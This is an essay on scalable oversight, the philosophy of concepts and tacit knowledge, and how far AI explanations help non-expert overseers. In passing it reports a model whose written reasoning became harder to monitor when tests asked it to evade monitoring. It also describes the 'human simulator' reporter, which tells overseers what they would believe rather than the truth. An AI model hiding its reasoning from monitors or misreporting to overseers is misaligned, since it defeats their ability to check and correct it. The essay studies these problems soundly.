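# How well AI explanations can convey expert concepts to overseers who lack them

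## Why overseers need concepts they do not have

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person, the overseer, must decide whether to accept, reject or correct an AI system's output. Overseers include programmers who review code from a language model, paid raters who compare two chatbot answers, and civil servants who sign off decisions that software has drafted.

Overseeing an AI system is manageable when the overseer knows the subject. It is much harder when the output depends on an expert concept, meaning a category or principle that specialists use in their judgements and people outside the field lack. Chess masters, molecular biologists and doctors who read medical images all rely on such concepts. AI systems now give answers that depend on expert concepts to anyone who asks, including non-experts, who lack training in the field but may be experts in another. The usual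 remedy is to attach an explanation, which is anything a system or person offers to help someone understand an answer, such as words, examples, highlighted evidence or contrasting images.

### A manager and a retinal photograph

Suppose a hospital manager without medical training must approve or reject a model's reading of a photograph of a patient's retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The model classifies the retina as severely damaged by diabetes, and its explanation gives "venous beading" as the reason.

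The manager looks up the term and learns that it refers to veins that swell and narrow along their length, like beads on a string. She understands the definition, but when she goes back to the photograph, some of the veins look perhaps a little uneven, and she can't tell whether this is the pattern or just what veins look like.

The manager might approve the model's reading because the explanation sounds competent. She might find a way to check it without seeing beading herself, such as comparing it with a recent letter from the patient's eye clinic. Or, with enough help, she might learn to see beading and then recognise it in the next patient's photograph without the model. Accepting an answer, being able to check it and learning the concept behind it are separate outcomes. An experiment that records only the manager's approvals cannot show whether she checked the reading or learned the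 concept.

### Why developers need human judgement

In a common method of training language models, raters compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. This trains the language model to produce whatever raters tend to approve of. If raters cannot tell a sound reading of a retinal image from a fluent but wrong one, they will reward fluency, and training will produce more of it.

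People also check systems after training, in tests before release and in daily use. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the systems' capabilities and limitations. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Article 14 does not clearly specify how much overseers must understand.

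Bodkin and colleagues are concerned with AI companies, where AI systems already write most of the new code. Anthropic counts its model Claude as "leading" a piece of research if Claude completes most of it while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition does not require the person to understand what she approves, and they call approval without comprehension meaningless. That goes a little too far, because her approval still settles who is responsible for the work, and she may catch an error by indirect means. But her approval gives no reason to believe the work is correct beyond whatever trust the system had already earned.

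The proposed remedy is an audit in which independent examiners question the responsible staff, who must explain the work without AI assistance. But the staff need not explain the root causes of a model's behaviour any better than the industry as a whole can.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise systems that are more capable than they are at the task. The idea began as a problem of limited resources. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discussed "scalable supervision" for goals that take too many resources to evaluate frequently. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) instead defined the problem by competence, where the system may outperform its supervisors on most of the skills the task requires.

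Both versions still appear in recent work. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists the cost of frequent human evaluation and the inherent complexity of what people must evaluate, such as book summaries, complex code and weather predictions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) raises both problems for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own and may work faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm oversight long before its content exceeds what experts can understand. This is plausible for expert reviewers in an AI laboratory, but the hospital manager cannot evaluate even a single photograph, and more time with it would not help her.

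Most proposals use AI systems to help with the supervision. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a training method in which a model's feedback largely replaces direct human supervision on whether answers are harmful. Its developers warned that such methods further automate decisions and may well obscure them. In another proposal, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks one by assessing the arguments rather than the task itself. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* rates the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

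These proposals are all hard to test, because if nobody can judge the system's answers, nobody can judge whether the supervision worked. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes how researchers get around this with a method called sandwiching. They choose a domain where the model is more capable than a lay supervisor but less capable than an expert. The lay supervisor tries to get good work out of the model, and the expert then assesses the results. Researchers hope that a technique that succeeds here will also succeed where no expert exists, but they can't run the same check there because it requires an expert.

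### Why not simply ask an expert?

In the hospital, the obvious answer is to phone an ophthalmologist, which is sound advice where specialists exist and have time. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends testing advanced systems in the ways professions already judge their own members. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for instance, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants.

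Experts are expensive, and their competence is narrower than the work AI systems now produce. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks so broad that no single human expert can verify the whole result. Each specialist is a non-expert on the parts outside their field.

Experts also have trouble checking claims in their own fields. *DeepFact* (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each specialist had published as first author on the subject, had proposed the questions that the reports answered, and chose the three of six reports they felt most confident about. They knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. On a small set of claims with reference verdicts, they were right 60.8% of the time. The researchers had picked important and risky claims, so the figure does not describe the average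 sentence in such a report. Still, the specialists had the relevant concepts and did not check these claims reliably. Reliable checking has other requirements too, including time and access to the underlying evidence.

### Forms of explanation in use today

What might the hospital manager find attached to the model's reading? Currently there are five main possibilities, and a product may combine them.

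Language models commonly write out their reasoning. The text might state that beading is present in two quarters of the retina and that this meets the criterion for severe disease. The manager can check whether the conclusion follows from the premise, but not whether the premise is true. The text also may not be fully faithful, meaning that it may not accurately report what produced the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributed this to the model's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and to its need for fewer written steps. It said that Astra still seems to struggle to conceal its reasoning on complex tasks.

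Explanations for images often highlight the parts of the photograph that most affected the model's output, usually with a heat map. This shows the manager where to look but not what to look for. A bright patch over a vein would look much the same whether the model had reacted to the vein or to a smudge on the lens.

The system might instead show her examples, such as photographs from earlier patients with the same diagnosis, or a healthy retina beside a diseased one. These show her the pattern instead of naming it, but any two photographs differ in dozens of ways, and she has to work out which difference matters.

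Some researchers search a model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output, for concepts that people already have names for. They collect photographs that specialists have labelled for a feature such as beading, look for a numerical pattern that accompanies the label, and then test whether the pattern appears when the model processes a new photograph. The manager might receive a short table that rates beading as strong and bleeding as weak. An ophthalmologist could use the table to check whether the model had responded to the right features, but the manager would still not know what beading is.

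Finally, conversation lets the overseer ask questions. Bowman and colleagues tested this as a baseline for scalable oversight. Participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, which asks about long stories they didn't have time to read in full. People with the model did substantially better than people alone, and also better than the model alone.

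The gain on MMLU may not mean that conversation taught the participants anything. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts and found that conversations ending in a right answer contained fewer human turns than those ending in a wrong one (4.5 on average against 5.6), and that accuracy was highest where the participant had not asked the model anything. Part of this may only reflect that people talk more about hard questions, but it also fits a simple strategy in which people answer when they know the answer and otherwise defer to the model. A pair that works this way can do better than either the person or the model alone without any critical assessment of the model's claims. The hospital manager, who never knows the answer, would defer every time. The pattern did not appear on QuALITY, where prior knowledge was of no use, so the gain there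 needs another explanation.

### How wide the gap can be

One widely used measure of the distance between experts and laypeople comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions at graduate level and made them "Google-proof", meaning that a search engine should be of little help. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the human results:

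| Who answered | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the field | 65% |
| Skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access, over 30 minutes per question on average | 34% |
| Random guessing among four options | 25% |

With half an hour and full web access, capable people thus scored nine percentage points above chance, while people trained in the field scored forty points above it. The gap is wide partly because the question writers tried to make the answers hard to find by searching, and a random sample of scientific questions would show a smaller one. Models of 2026 score about 96% on the hardest 198 of the questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, and Epoch AI calls the test "clearly saturated". These scores are not directly comparable with the human ones, which cover the full set, but a layperson overseeing such a model on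 questions like these could rarely confirm its answers by looking things up.

The non-experts in GPQA answered questions without seeing an expert's answer or explanation. Their score shows how much an explanation would have to help them, but not whether an explanation could do so.

Recchia and colleagues came closer to the overseer's actual situation. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first saw a long answer to each question from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and they knew the model was usually but not always right. They then researched online for about 20 minutes without AI tools. Half of them also received suggestions from the same model on what to investigate. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants finished at 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have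 done about as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

The research helped somewhat, as people moved less strongly towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But they still moved towards wrong answers, and ended up more confident in them than before they started checking. One participant, stuck on a legal question, wrote that they "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The study shows that access to facts is a poor substitute for the concepts people need to judge which facts matter. However, it tested simple forms of help with an old model, and Recchia and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from it about scalable oversight in general.

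Whether a better explanation could have supplied those concepts may depend on the concept. A legal rule with a list of exceptions is already in words, whereas the look of a diseased vein is not. Which expert concepts can an explanation convey to someone who lacks them, and how can anyone tell that it has done so, when a person who feels that she understands may only have been persuaded? Some expertise is also tacit, meaning that experts use it but cannot fully state it. If ophthalmologists cannot explain how they recognise a beaded vein, what could a model's explanation give the manager, and on what grounds should she approve or reject the reading?

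## What it means to convey a concept

The hospital manager can define venous beading but cannot find it in a photograph, so it is unclear whether she has the concept. One long-standing view in philosophy is that having a concept means being able to do certain things. For example, having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from everything else and to draw certain inferences about them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Concepts*, 2005). Overseers also have to make decisions, so they need a third ability, which is to use the concept in a task.

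An ophthalmologist who has the concept of venous beading can, without help, sort photographs she has never seen into those that show beading and those that don't. She can also infer from beading in two quarters of a retina that the disease is severe, and use that to decide how soon to see the patient.

A person can have some of these abilities without the others. A colour-blind person may know that ripe strawberries are red and that everything red is coloured, yet be unable to sort crayons by colour. Similarly, the manager can follow the inference from beading to severe disease but can't sort the photographs.

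In *Having Concepts*, the philosopher Fodor attacked the idea that concepts consist of abilities. One of his objections is about which inferences a person must be able to draw to have a concept. If having the concept of a tree requires every inference about trees, two people who disagree about anything to do with trees have different concepts of a tree, and hardly anyone shares a concept with anyone else. If it requires only some inferences, there must be a principle that picks them out, and Fodor argued that nobody has found one. On his own view, having the concept of a dog is just being able to think about dogs as dogs. By that standard, the manager has the concept of venous beading as soon as she can wonder whether the patient has it.

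That may be right as a theory of thought, but it is too low a standard for oversight, because she would meet it and still be unable to catch a wrong reading. Bengson and Moffett hold that merely possessing a concept takes relatively little, whereas mastering one that is tied to an ability requires having that ability. An overseer needs mastery, so the inferences that count are the ones that could change her decision, and specialists can usually list them. Mastery also comes in degrees. Someone might recognise beading in an obvious case but miss it in a faint one, and Bulov argues in *Metaphysics of concepts* that treating concepts as sets of abilities accounts for such partial possession.

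### People who have the word and only part of the concept

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He knew that both were common trees that shed their leaves. Even so, when he used the word "elm" he was talking about elms. Putnam explained this by saying that speakers divide the work of language. People who wear gold rings need the word "gold", but they don't need to be able to tell gold from an imitation, as long as they can turn to somebody who can.

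How much each speaker must personally know to count as knowing a word depends on the community and the subject. Someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not learned the word "tiger", but few English speakers would say Putnam didn't know the word "elm" because he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He imagined a stricter community, where anyone who confused the two trees would count as not knowing the words. The manager faces two such standards, because her grasp of "venous beading" is good enough for discussing the patient but not for approving the model's reading.

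Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, described a man who has had arthritis for years. He knows that it stiffens the joints, that it comes in several kinds and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, he accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

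Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatic complaints. There, his remark about his thigh would fit the standard use of the word. Burge concluded that the man's beliefs differ between the two communities although nothing inside him does, because what he believes depends partly on how the people around him use the word. Some philosophers reply that the man has his own concept of arthritis. On either view, the man in the original community misclassifies the pain in his thigh by his doctor's standards, and his mistake would probably go unnoticed in a conversation only about hands and ankles. Someone would have to ask him about a case near the edge of the concept to find out what he has grasped.

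Both men can use a word they have not mastered because someone else understands it better. According to Recanati's *Deferential Concepts*, a person can do this if she defers, directly or through a chain of other people, to someone who has mastered the word. When the manager repeats the model's phrase "venous beading", the chain can end with an ophthalmologist. If a model used a term for a pattern that no human had noticed, the chain could only end with the model.

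An overseer who can repeat a term can therefore talk about the right thing, look it up, ask a specialist a sensible question and understand the correction. But she cannot tell from the photograph alone when the model has applied the term to the wrong vein.

### Four results of an explanation

An explanation may lead an overseer to defer (accept the answer on trust), to check the answer, or to acquire the concept behind it. It may also let her predict the model's answers on other photographs. These four results are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but in the hospital each can occur alone.

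If the manager approves the reading only because the explanation sounds competent, she has only deferred. She still could not check the next reading, predict it or make it herself.

Now suppose the explanation describes the beading as long-standing. The manager finds a letter from the eye clinic, written a month earlier, reporting that an ophthalmologist examined the same eye and recorded no beading, so she sends the reading back. She has checked a claim without deferring to the model, even though she can't point to a beaded vein or predict the model's reading of the next patient.

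Predicting the model's output takes yet another kind of knowledge. Over several weeks the manager might notice that the heat maps always highlight the corner where one old camera prints the date, and that the model rates every photograph from that camera as severe. She can now predict its rating for those photographs. This is valuable because it gives her a reason to distrust the system, but she has learned nothing about veins and still can't say which of those patients are severely ill.

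Finally, the system might show her photographs of beaded and healthy veins, labelled by specialists, until she can recognise beading in new patients. If a cataract blurs the veins in a later photograph and the model classifies the case as severe, she can't use the concept to check that classification, so she asks for another photograph instead of deferring to the model. The concept also won't help her predict the model's answers if the model has been responding to the camera rather than to beading. In that case, the explanation would have taught her a real medical concept without being faithful to how the model reached its answers.

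What an overseer needs from an explanation depends on her job. If she only has to approve one decision, a reliable way to check it may be enough. Acquiring the concept matters more when she has no letter to consult and the photograph is the only evidence.

### Where human and machine concepts overlap

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps to solve a task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. For example, a person who grasps what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds. The central test of whether something is a concept is to pass it to another agent and see whether it helps that agent with the task. The researchers studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and taught grandmasters some of the concepts they found in it.

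This definition suits experiments because success is visible, and it closely fits the third ability, use in a task. It needs some care when the question is what a person has learned. The other agent may be a program, as when Schut and colleagues screened their candidate concepts by teaching them to another AI system before any grandmaster saw them. A human may be unable to learn a pattern that one network can pick up from another. People can also improve without learning the concept. Someone who identifies more birds after a lesson on beaks may just have started to look harder at the feathers.

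Schut and colleagues picture human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. They argue that most research on explaining models has tried to fit all machine knowledge into the overlap, and they focus on the part that only machines have. The best-known candidate for such knowledge comes from the board game Go. In 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol astonished the commentators, and players still discuss it.

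For the hospital, the picture needs a third circle, because "what people know" groups the manager with the ophthalmologist. Venous beading falls where the specialist's and the model's circles overlap, outside the manager's. This is the better situation for her, because a specialist can check whether the explanation has conveyed the concept correctly. When only the model has a concept, there are no expert answers to compare with the learner's. In chess, a strong program can partly solve this problem by evaluating the learner's moves, but many fields have no equivalent check.

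### Do machine concepts need new words?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the same two circles and argue that the words people already have will not bridge them. Their argument has four steps:

1. People and machines divide up the world differently. Even where a model seems to share a human category, such as positive sentiment or good code, a close look would show differences.
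2. Understanding and controlling a model are problems of communication. People have to get their concepts across to the model and learn the concepts that it uses.
3. Communication works best at a middling level of detail. A full account of a network's calculations is too fine to be useful, while a record of inputs and outputs is too coarse. Words that survive in a language tend to fall in between.
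4. A familiar word brings its human meaning with it. Researchers who call part of a network a "sentiment neuron" will tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment.

They conclude that people should coin new words for machine concepts, and for human concepts they want machines to learn. They also tried this on language models, with words the models could use in prompts.

Much of the argument depends on its first step, which Hewitt and colleagues assume without trying to prove. A critic could reply that models have come to share more human concepts as they have grown, and that the remaining differences will disappear. Hewitt and colleagues answer that systems with superhuman abilities are likely to widen the gap, because people do not yet know how to do what those systems do. That is plausible for Go, but less obvious for a model that has learned mainly from human writing. Superior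 performance could also come from applying familiar concepts faster and more consistently.

A more direct objection is that people usually teach new concepts by combining old ones. The classical theory of concepts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, holds that people acquire complex concepts in general this way. A learner who has "unmarried" and "man", for example, can put together "bachelor". If machine concepts are like that, a long enough description in plain English should convey them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may be possible for any concept, but reply that it would be too cumbersome to work with. People who had no word for a house would have to describe one every time, and could not go on to form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

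This concession makes their conclusion weaker than the title of their paper. If a description is always possible, new words are worth coining because they make communication about machine concepts quicker and more flexible, but understanding does not strictly depend on them. They also note that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. People given only a new word could refer to the concept without understanding it, as Putnam could with elms, but they would have no equivalent of a botanist to ask.

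The hospital manager has already run into a weakness in this objection. She understood all the old concepts combined in the definition she looked up, and she had the specialists' word as well, but she couldn't learn from either how much swelling counts or what ordinary unevenness looks like. Combining old concepts works well for a concept that has a strict definition. Fodor doubted that many concepts do, and saw no reason to think that even "bachelor" has "unmarried" as a part.

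### When a model's categories do not match a person's

An overseer might ask the model to answer in her own concepts instead of learning the model's. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores why this is difficult. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a security camera will show after any series of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks good. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the tampered camera still showed it in place. To predict that video correctly, the system must somehow account for the tampering, so its owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

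Suppose they train an extra component, the reporter, to answer such questions, using situations simple enough that people can be sure of the truth. Training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" finds how the system represents the diamond's location and converts that into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that. People are always right in the training examples, so the two reporters give the same answers there. They differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the owners most need a true answer.

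The difficulty of building the translator depends on how the system's categories relate to human ones. A person might think of the diamond as in the vault or in a robber's bag, while the system records what occupies each point in space, and a simple rule converts one into the other. Christiano and colleagues also consider systems that represent the world only as atoms, which they think unlikely, and systems that predict how society will behave from principles about the spread of ideas, without representing what any individual wants. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the system's categories are neither finer nor broader than human ones and may not look like categories. They acknowledge that language models may work mostly with human concepts that researchers have yet to locate.

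The same doubt applies to the words "venous beading" in the explanation of a retinal photograph. The model may have a category that corresponds to beading, or it may have classified the photograph by a feature that ophthalmologists have no name for and added the phrase because reports on severe cases usually contain it. The manager would read the same sentence either way. An ophthalmologist could confirm that there is beading in the photograph, but that would not show that the model had relied on it.

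Christiano and colleagues require less of people than Hewitt and colleagues do. The diamond's owners don't have to learn how the theft works, because they can already ask "Is the diamond still there?" in their own terms. They would defer to the reporter, and the research problem is to make that deference safe. The manager might likewise ask whether the patient needs to see a doctor this month and never learn about veins. But the report on the diamond offers no training method that reliably produces the translator. It analyses deliberately simplified systems and looks for the worst case. Christiano and colleagues were also unsure whether mismatched categories accounted for 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

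### Prerequisites

To acquire the concept, the overseer first needs other concepts. To recognise venous beading, for example, she has to tell veins from arteries, know how much a healthy vein varies in width, and distinguish a narrowing from a place where another vessel crosses over. Schut and colleagues and Hewitt and colleagues both cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky on this point, who described a zone between what a learner can do alone and what she can do with help. Schut and colleagues worked with top grandmasters partly because AlphaZero's ideas seemed more likely to fall within that zone for them than for weaker players.

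Whether an explanation conveys a concept depends heavily on what the learner already knows. Suppose a concept rests on ten others, and an explanation conveys each of them with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. The probability that it conveys all ten is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so it fails about two times in three. An equally good explanation would succeed with probability of about 0.73 for a learner who already has seven of the ten, and 0.9 for one who has nine.

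These numbers are only illustrative, and the chance of grasping all ten points depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A learner who has grasped one point is usually more likely to grasp the next, because she is attentive, has a relevant background or can build on what she has just learned. In the extreme case, each learner grasps either every point or none, and the chance of grasping all ten is 0.9. But if the learner has only an hour, time spent on one point is taken from the others, so grasping one makes her more likely to miss another. In principle, every learner could miss exactly one of the ten, and nobody would acquire the whole concept even though each point still got across nine times out of ten.

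The calculation also assumes that the teacher explains each point only once. If the teacher can find out which points the learner missed and explain them again with the same chance of success, the learner understands each point with probability 0.99, and all ten with probability of about 0.90. This gain depends on noticing the failures, which is hard when a learner with one gap sounds as if he has understood everything, as Burge's patient did until he mentioned his thigh. It also depends on the teacher being able to list the ten points, and an ophthalmologist who recognises a beaded vein at a glance may not know what she bases that judgement on.

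## Tacit knowledge and the argument that it cannot be explained

An ophthalmologist who recognises a beaded vein at a glance, but cannot fully say how, has tacit knowledge. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". Recognising faces is a standard example. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowded station, but few could describe the friend well enough for a stranger to do the same.

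The phrase leaves open why people cannot tell. The ophthalmologist may never have tried to put her knowledge into words, or she may be relying on something that cannot be put into words. The hospital manager is much more likely to learn from an explanation in the first case.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. Someone may swim well and know few facts about swimming, while someone who has read every book on the subject may sink. Ryle was arguing against a view now called intellectualism, on which intelligent action consists in applying facts that the person has first considered. His main argument is a regress. Philosophers disagree about how exactly to reconstruct it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, but a common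 version runs as follows:

1. Suppose that knowing how to do something consists in knowing a fact about how to do it.
2. To use her knowledge of a fact, a person must first contemplate that fact.
3. Contemplating a fact is itself something people do, so she must know how to do it.
4. By step 1, this requires her to know a further fact, which by step 2 she must also contemplate first, and so on without end.

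She would never get round to acting. Since people do act, Ryle concluded that nobody can define knowing how in terms of knowing that.

The manager has a similar problem with her definition of venous beading, which does not specify how much swelling counts. A second rule could set a threshold, but then she would need to know where along the vein to measure. At some point she must be able to follow a rule without another rule for how to apply it.

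Even mathematics depends on such abilities. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) gives the example of a teacher who explains how to solve equations by collecting every x on one side and changing the signs. A pupil can learn these rules in a week, but only by drawing on knowledge that nobody teaches in any particular week, such as that x is the same symbol in chalk and in print, and that it may stand for different numbers in different equations. Someone who tried to write down all the rules for using x would end up listing every past use of it, and the list would not show a pupil how to use x in a new case.

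Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, replied that Ryle's regress works only if "contemplate" changes meaning between steps 2 and 3. If it means deliberately thinking about a fact, step 2 is false, because people open doors without thinking about door handles. If it means something that happens automatically whenever people use what they know, step 2 may be true, but step 3 fails, because nobody needs to know how to do what happens automatically. Stanley and Williamson hold that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a particular way of riding is a way to ride one, and grasping this in a practical manner.

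The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects that the regress then restarts one level down, because a person can grasp a fact properly or improperly. Stanley later argued that automatic mechanisms end the regress, and *Problems with Intellectualism* replies that appealing to such mechanisms cannot account for skilled action. The dispute is still open. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, describes the 2001 paper as highly contested.

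The outcome of this debate matters less to an overseer than one might expect, because neither theory settles how much of the ophthalmologist's knowledge an explanation can pass on. If Stanley and Williamson are right, she knows a fact about how beaded veins look, but she may only be able to express it by pointing at one and saying "like this". If Ryle is right, her knowledge is an ability, and the manager may still be able to acquire it by practising with the help of an explanation.

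### Why knowledge stays tacit

In *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, Kiesling (2010) quotes Collins's complaint that Polanyi "made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is". In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) therefore divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, according to what keeps it tacit.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. It may stay unsaid because experts want to keep it secret or assume that everyone already knows it. Suppose one camera at the eye clinic makes healthy veins look uneven near the edge of the picture, so the ophthalmologists ignore that area. They have never written this down because they assume everyone there knows it. One sentence would explain it fully to the manager, but she would not know to ask, and the specialists would not think to tell her.

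Somatic tacit knowledge is the ability to do something, such as balance on a bicycle, without being able to describe how the body and brain do it. A physicist can write down equations for balance, but a learner could not solve them fast enough to stay upright. The ophthalmologist's ability to see beading is probably largely of this kind. An explanation could tell the manager where to look and show her well-chosen pairs of photographs, which might greatly shorten her training, but she would still have to practise. A good description of the pattern might also allow an engineer to build a tool that measures the width of a vein at many points. The manager could then use the measurements to check for beading without learning to see it.

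Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, like the unwritten rules of a language. Collins points out that cycling also involves some of this knowledge, since a cyclist in traffic has to know how other road users behave. That behavior differs between cities and changes over the years. At the eye clinic, a colleague's note of "possible beading" might be a serious warning or a routine precaution, depending on the department's habits. The manager could learn from an explanation what the phrase means there now, but this would not prepare her for the next unfamiliar phrase or let her know when the meaning of the old one had changed. For that she would have to keep talking to the people who use these phrases.

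The collective kind is the most disputed. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge (2013)* objects that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact, not that any knowledge belongs to the group itself. The dispute matters for social theory, but the manager would have to learn from contact with the clinic's staff either way.

### The laser that nobody built from written instructions

The best-known evidence that written explanations can fail, even between experts, is Collins's 1974 study of the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser early in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

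In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later the North American scientists who had passed the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed, and the builders had to go back with more questions.

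Rivalry was partly to blame. One scientist told Collins that he gave visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Some laboratories answered every question but volunteered nothing, which protected their secrets because visitors did not know what was important enough to ask about. An overseer who questions a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject has the same difficulty, even if the chatbot is not deliberately withholding anything.

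But the successful builders did not fully understand their own lasers either. One had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later described a detail that many people had missed. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance, which resists rapid changes in current. People who had seen a working laser copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. Those who worked from a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench and used a longer wire, and their lasers did not work. The diagram correctly showed which parts connect, but circuit diagrams do not show how far apart the parts should be.

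Explanations could also include too much. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which the recipients could not manage. But another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes it had filed to shape using rough templates, and an American one built a working laser using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

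In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins added that nobody had succeeded with the help of a "middle man", someone who passed on information but had not built the laser himself. A language model that explains a laboratory technique may be a middle man in this sense, although it will have read far more about the subject than any of Collins's physicists.

Collins's study was a set of interviews about a few laboratories, and he accepted that someone might yet build the laser from published sources. The early articles were also poor explanations. He thought they were meant mainly to establish who had been first, and one of the inventors' colleagues told him that a published article never contains enough for others to repeat the work. A later article was much more thorough, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory set out to follow it, but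 telephoned its writers first to check the measurements. The early failures therefore show that those articles were insufficient, but not that any article would have been.

### The pessimistic argument

Polanyi's phrase, Ryle's regress and the laser study all seem to support a pessimistic conclusion about overseeing AI systems:

1. Expert judgement rests on knowledge that the expert cannot state.
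2. No explanation can convey what the expert cannot state.
3. An overseer needs that knowledge to judge output that depends on expert judgement.
4. Therefore, explanations cannot equip an overseer to judge such output.

Each of the three premises is either false or true only in a weaker form. If all three were true, the conclusion would follow and would apply equally to an AI expert, so developers would be wasting their time trying to write better explanations for non-experts.

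### Unstated knowledge that learners already share

It is hard to deny that expert judgement rests partly on unstated knowledge. Collins holds that all knowledge, "however pure", rests partly on it. *Introduction* (2014), a book chapter on Collins's account, reports that Polanyi likewise called wholly explicit knowledge "unthinkable".

If they are right, however, the presence of tacit knowledge is not enough to make an explanation fail. Algebra depends on tacit knowledge too, but teachers can explain it because their pupils already have most of that knowledge. An overseer is hindered only by the tacit knowledge she does not share with the expert. A second ophthalmologist could read "venous beading in the upper left quarter" and spot it immediately, while the manager might not see it at all. She would do better with an explanation of a tax rule, since she already knows how to read official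 prose, though she might still misjudge how a court would interpret "reasonable".

Research on how experts teach novices has found that experts also leave out a good deal that they could state if someone asked the right question. It is therefore often premature to conclude that an expert cannot put something into words.

### What others can put into words

Anyone who claims that no explanation can convey what an expert cannot state assumes that nobody else can state it either. The laser study contains a counterexample. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory realised that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, a component then considered insignificant. He put into words something the builders had got right without knowing that it mattered. Decades later, Collins explained the importance of short wires to readers of a physics magazine in only a few sentences.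 Researchers have also explained more obviously perceptual skills, such as telling the sex of day-old chicks, and some now use language models to put what experts do into words.

People can also explain something by picking out examples instead of describing it. A witness who cannot describe a face can often pick it out from a set of photographs, and the police then know what the suspect looks like. An ophthalmologist can likewise sort photographs of veins into beaded and healthy ones without stating her criteria, and a learner can study the two piles.

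However, putting someone else's knowledge into words may itself require expertise, since the Canadian scientist noticed the transformer only because of his previous experience. The explanation may also be wrong, as at least three of the four contradictory theories of the laser must have been. Even a correct explanation is of little use to a person who cannot apply it in time, as with the equations for balancing a bicycle. If only an AI system has the knowledge, no second expert can point out what the system missed. But researchers can alter a photograph in thousands of small ways and record how the model's answer changes, which would be impractical with an ophthalmologist.

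### Judging without doing

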